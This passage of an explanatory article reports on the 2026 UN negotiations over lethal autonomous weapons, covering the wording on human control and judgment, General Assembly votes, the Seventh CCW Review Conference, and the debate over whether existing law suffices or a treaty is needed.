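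The chair then issued a revised draft on 3 September. He had deleted an earlier paragraph that told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he could find no verb that everyone would accept. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

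### What the final report would require of a commander

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The new word order stayed in place. In its statement for the record before the adoption, Turkey quoted the phrase as "control and human judgment" and said it did not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. The American delegate used the same phrase the following week when praising the report at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The transcript of that meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also contains the chair's summary, in which he described a requirement of control and human judgment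 to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them directly or indirectly.

| Text | Phrase on the human role | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "human-machine interaction" | Any form, at any stage of the weapon's life |
| Draft of December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Adds limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements |
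| Draft of July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | Drops the restriction to military objects, and makes clear that control need not be constant or direct |
| Final report, September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Reverses the order, so that "human" describes only the judgment |

Suppose a commander wants to send a drone to search 40 kilometres of road for armoured vehicles. The search will last six hours, and the commander expects to lose contact after the first hour. In the second hour, families fleeing a nearby town start using the road.

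According to the chair's and Italy's accounts of the report, the commander would have to judge before launch whether the attack would be lawful and limit the drone accordingly. Setting its area and target description could count as indirect control. The commander would apparently not need a way to call the drone back. Under Ireland's proposal, the commander would have needed either a link that survived jamming or a much shorter search followed by a new decision. If the commander should have expected the families to be there, the launch would be unlawful under either wording, because existing law requires attackers to take foreseeable civilian harm into account.

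The agreed phrase is therefore closer to the American idea of judgment than to Article 36's idea of control. It omits "meaningful", which earlier drafts had already replaced with "context-appropriate". The UN's disarmament office lists a side event during the last session whose title includes the words "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026). The shift is partly one of emphasis, since Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 test of meaningful human control did not require anyone to be able to recall a weapon either.

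Delegations disagreed about how much the group had achieved. At the United Nations preparatory meeting, the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France listed several missing subjects, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

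That last gap matters because the rule would have stopped a weapon from widening its own search or choosing a new type of target. Turkey was still recording how it understood a paragraph about mission parameters on the afternoon before the adoption. The group either cut the rule that evening or kept a weaker version than France wanted.

### Votes in the General Assembly

States that wanted faster progress had also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority can pass a resolution. These resolutions do not bind governments, but they show how much support an idea has.

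In December 2023 the Assembly voted by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on states' views. The United States voted in favour, and Russia and India voted against. His July 2024 report summarises the submissions and adds his own conclusions. He repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints the report for students at a model UN. A second resolution in December 2024 passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York.

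In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution that supported the Geneva talks but did not call for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the campaign launched in London in 2013, called this extremely disappointing.

In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and called for negotiations on an instrument. According to Anews, the ICRC counted 163 states that supported the resolution. If that count is right, the resolution won more votes than the previous year's weaker one.

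The 163 states that voted in favour do not necessarily want a binding treaty, since an "instrument" can be non-binding. Far fewer governments asked for a treaty in Geneva the following month. The CCW has only 128 members, so at least 35 of the states that voted in favour have no say in its decisions.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years. The one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the experts' report. By August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

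The conference did not get that far. Diplomats told the Greek outlet Infocom that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The negotiators then spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The procedural dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states were complying with the convention and its existing protocols.

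According to The Guardian, as reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Russia obstructed tougher limits by dragging out the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules either. Infocom also names Israel as an opponent. More than 95 states wanted a treaty by Stop Killer Robots' count, and more than 100 according to The Guardian. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, was among those that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

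The conference agreed to two more years of work instead. During 2027 and 2028 the expert group will develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is due to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The members had not committed to making the rules binding, according to an Associated Press report cited by LB.ua.

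The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate by requiring the group to develop an instrument, not only its elements. In other respects it resembles what the United States asked for in September, when its delegate wanted a mandate of several years and more work on how existing rules apply. Austria warned at the same meeting that further deliberation would not settle the outstanding issues.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the mandate fell short of the Secretary-General's goal of a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

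Campaigners had little chance to influence the final bargaining. Stop Killer Robots complained that civil society and observers were shut out of many discussions. Russia had made it easier to exclude them when its delegate warned, at the experts' last session, that he would reopen the rules of procedure if outside organisations accused any state.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has shown why they need extra restrictions. It says it values human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. It also claims that these weapons can reduce harm in war. Israel agrees that existing law is sufficient. Turkey said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty, and India warned against stigmatising new technology or holding back legitimate research.

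The United States opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, but its delegate conceded that states still need to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when to review a modified weapon. The delegate proposed that governments exchange information about what they already do.

Supporters of a treaty answer that the law is too general to guide a commander or a designer. Austria's delegate feared a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The dispute over paragraph 36, the July draft's rule on human judgement and control, gives that fear some support. Norway and Israel both said they were describing what the law of war requires. Yet Norway thought a commander might have to reassess an attack in progress, while Israel denied that the law requires any human determination. If governments each apply their own reading, they could disagree about whether the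 same drone is lawful.

However, states could sign a protocol that repeated "control and human judgment" without resolving this disagreement, and go on interpreting the phrase as they do now. The ICRC's two proposed additions would change more, because a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting other targets to objects that are military by nature leave less room for interpretation. The ICRC acknowledges that both go beyond existing law, so a state that considers existing law sufficient has no reason to accept them.

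The other argument for a treaty, made by Human Rights Watch and its partners, is that rules should come before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice, when governments would have to give up weapons they rely on. Ukraine's experience makes a treaty more urgent but harder to agree on, since an army whose control links fail every day will resist a rule that requires a working link. The ICRC's proposals would let such an army use autonomous drones against tanks, but not against people.

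### Negotiating somewhere else

Because one state's objection can block agreement in the CCW, some treaty supporters want another forum. Stop Killer Robots pointed to the General Assembly before the conference, and Infocom reports that some observers and former military officials also think states should be ready to start a separate process. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of governments negotiated its own treaty in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008.

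Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which allows any member to propose a new protocol and requires a conference to negotiate it if a majority of members agree. A majority would be 65 of the 128 members, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states had adopted the convention itself, so a single state could still block it.

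Many governments want to keep the talks in the CCW because the main military powers are there. India, Japan and South Korea made this argument in September, and so did South Africa, although it wanted a mandate to negotiate. They fear that a second forum would produce competing rules.

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions support both sides. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither, and five European countries that border Russia have recently left the mine treaty. Yet more than 100 states belong to each, and the treaties have made the weapons harder to sell and to use without criticism. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could contain the bans that the CCW draft lacks, including one on targeting people. It would bind only the states that joined, and the states developing the most advanced weapons probably would not join.
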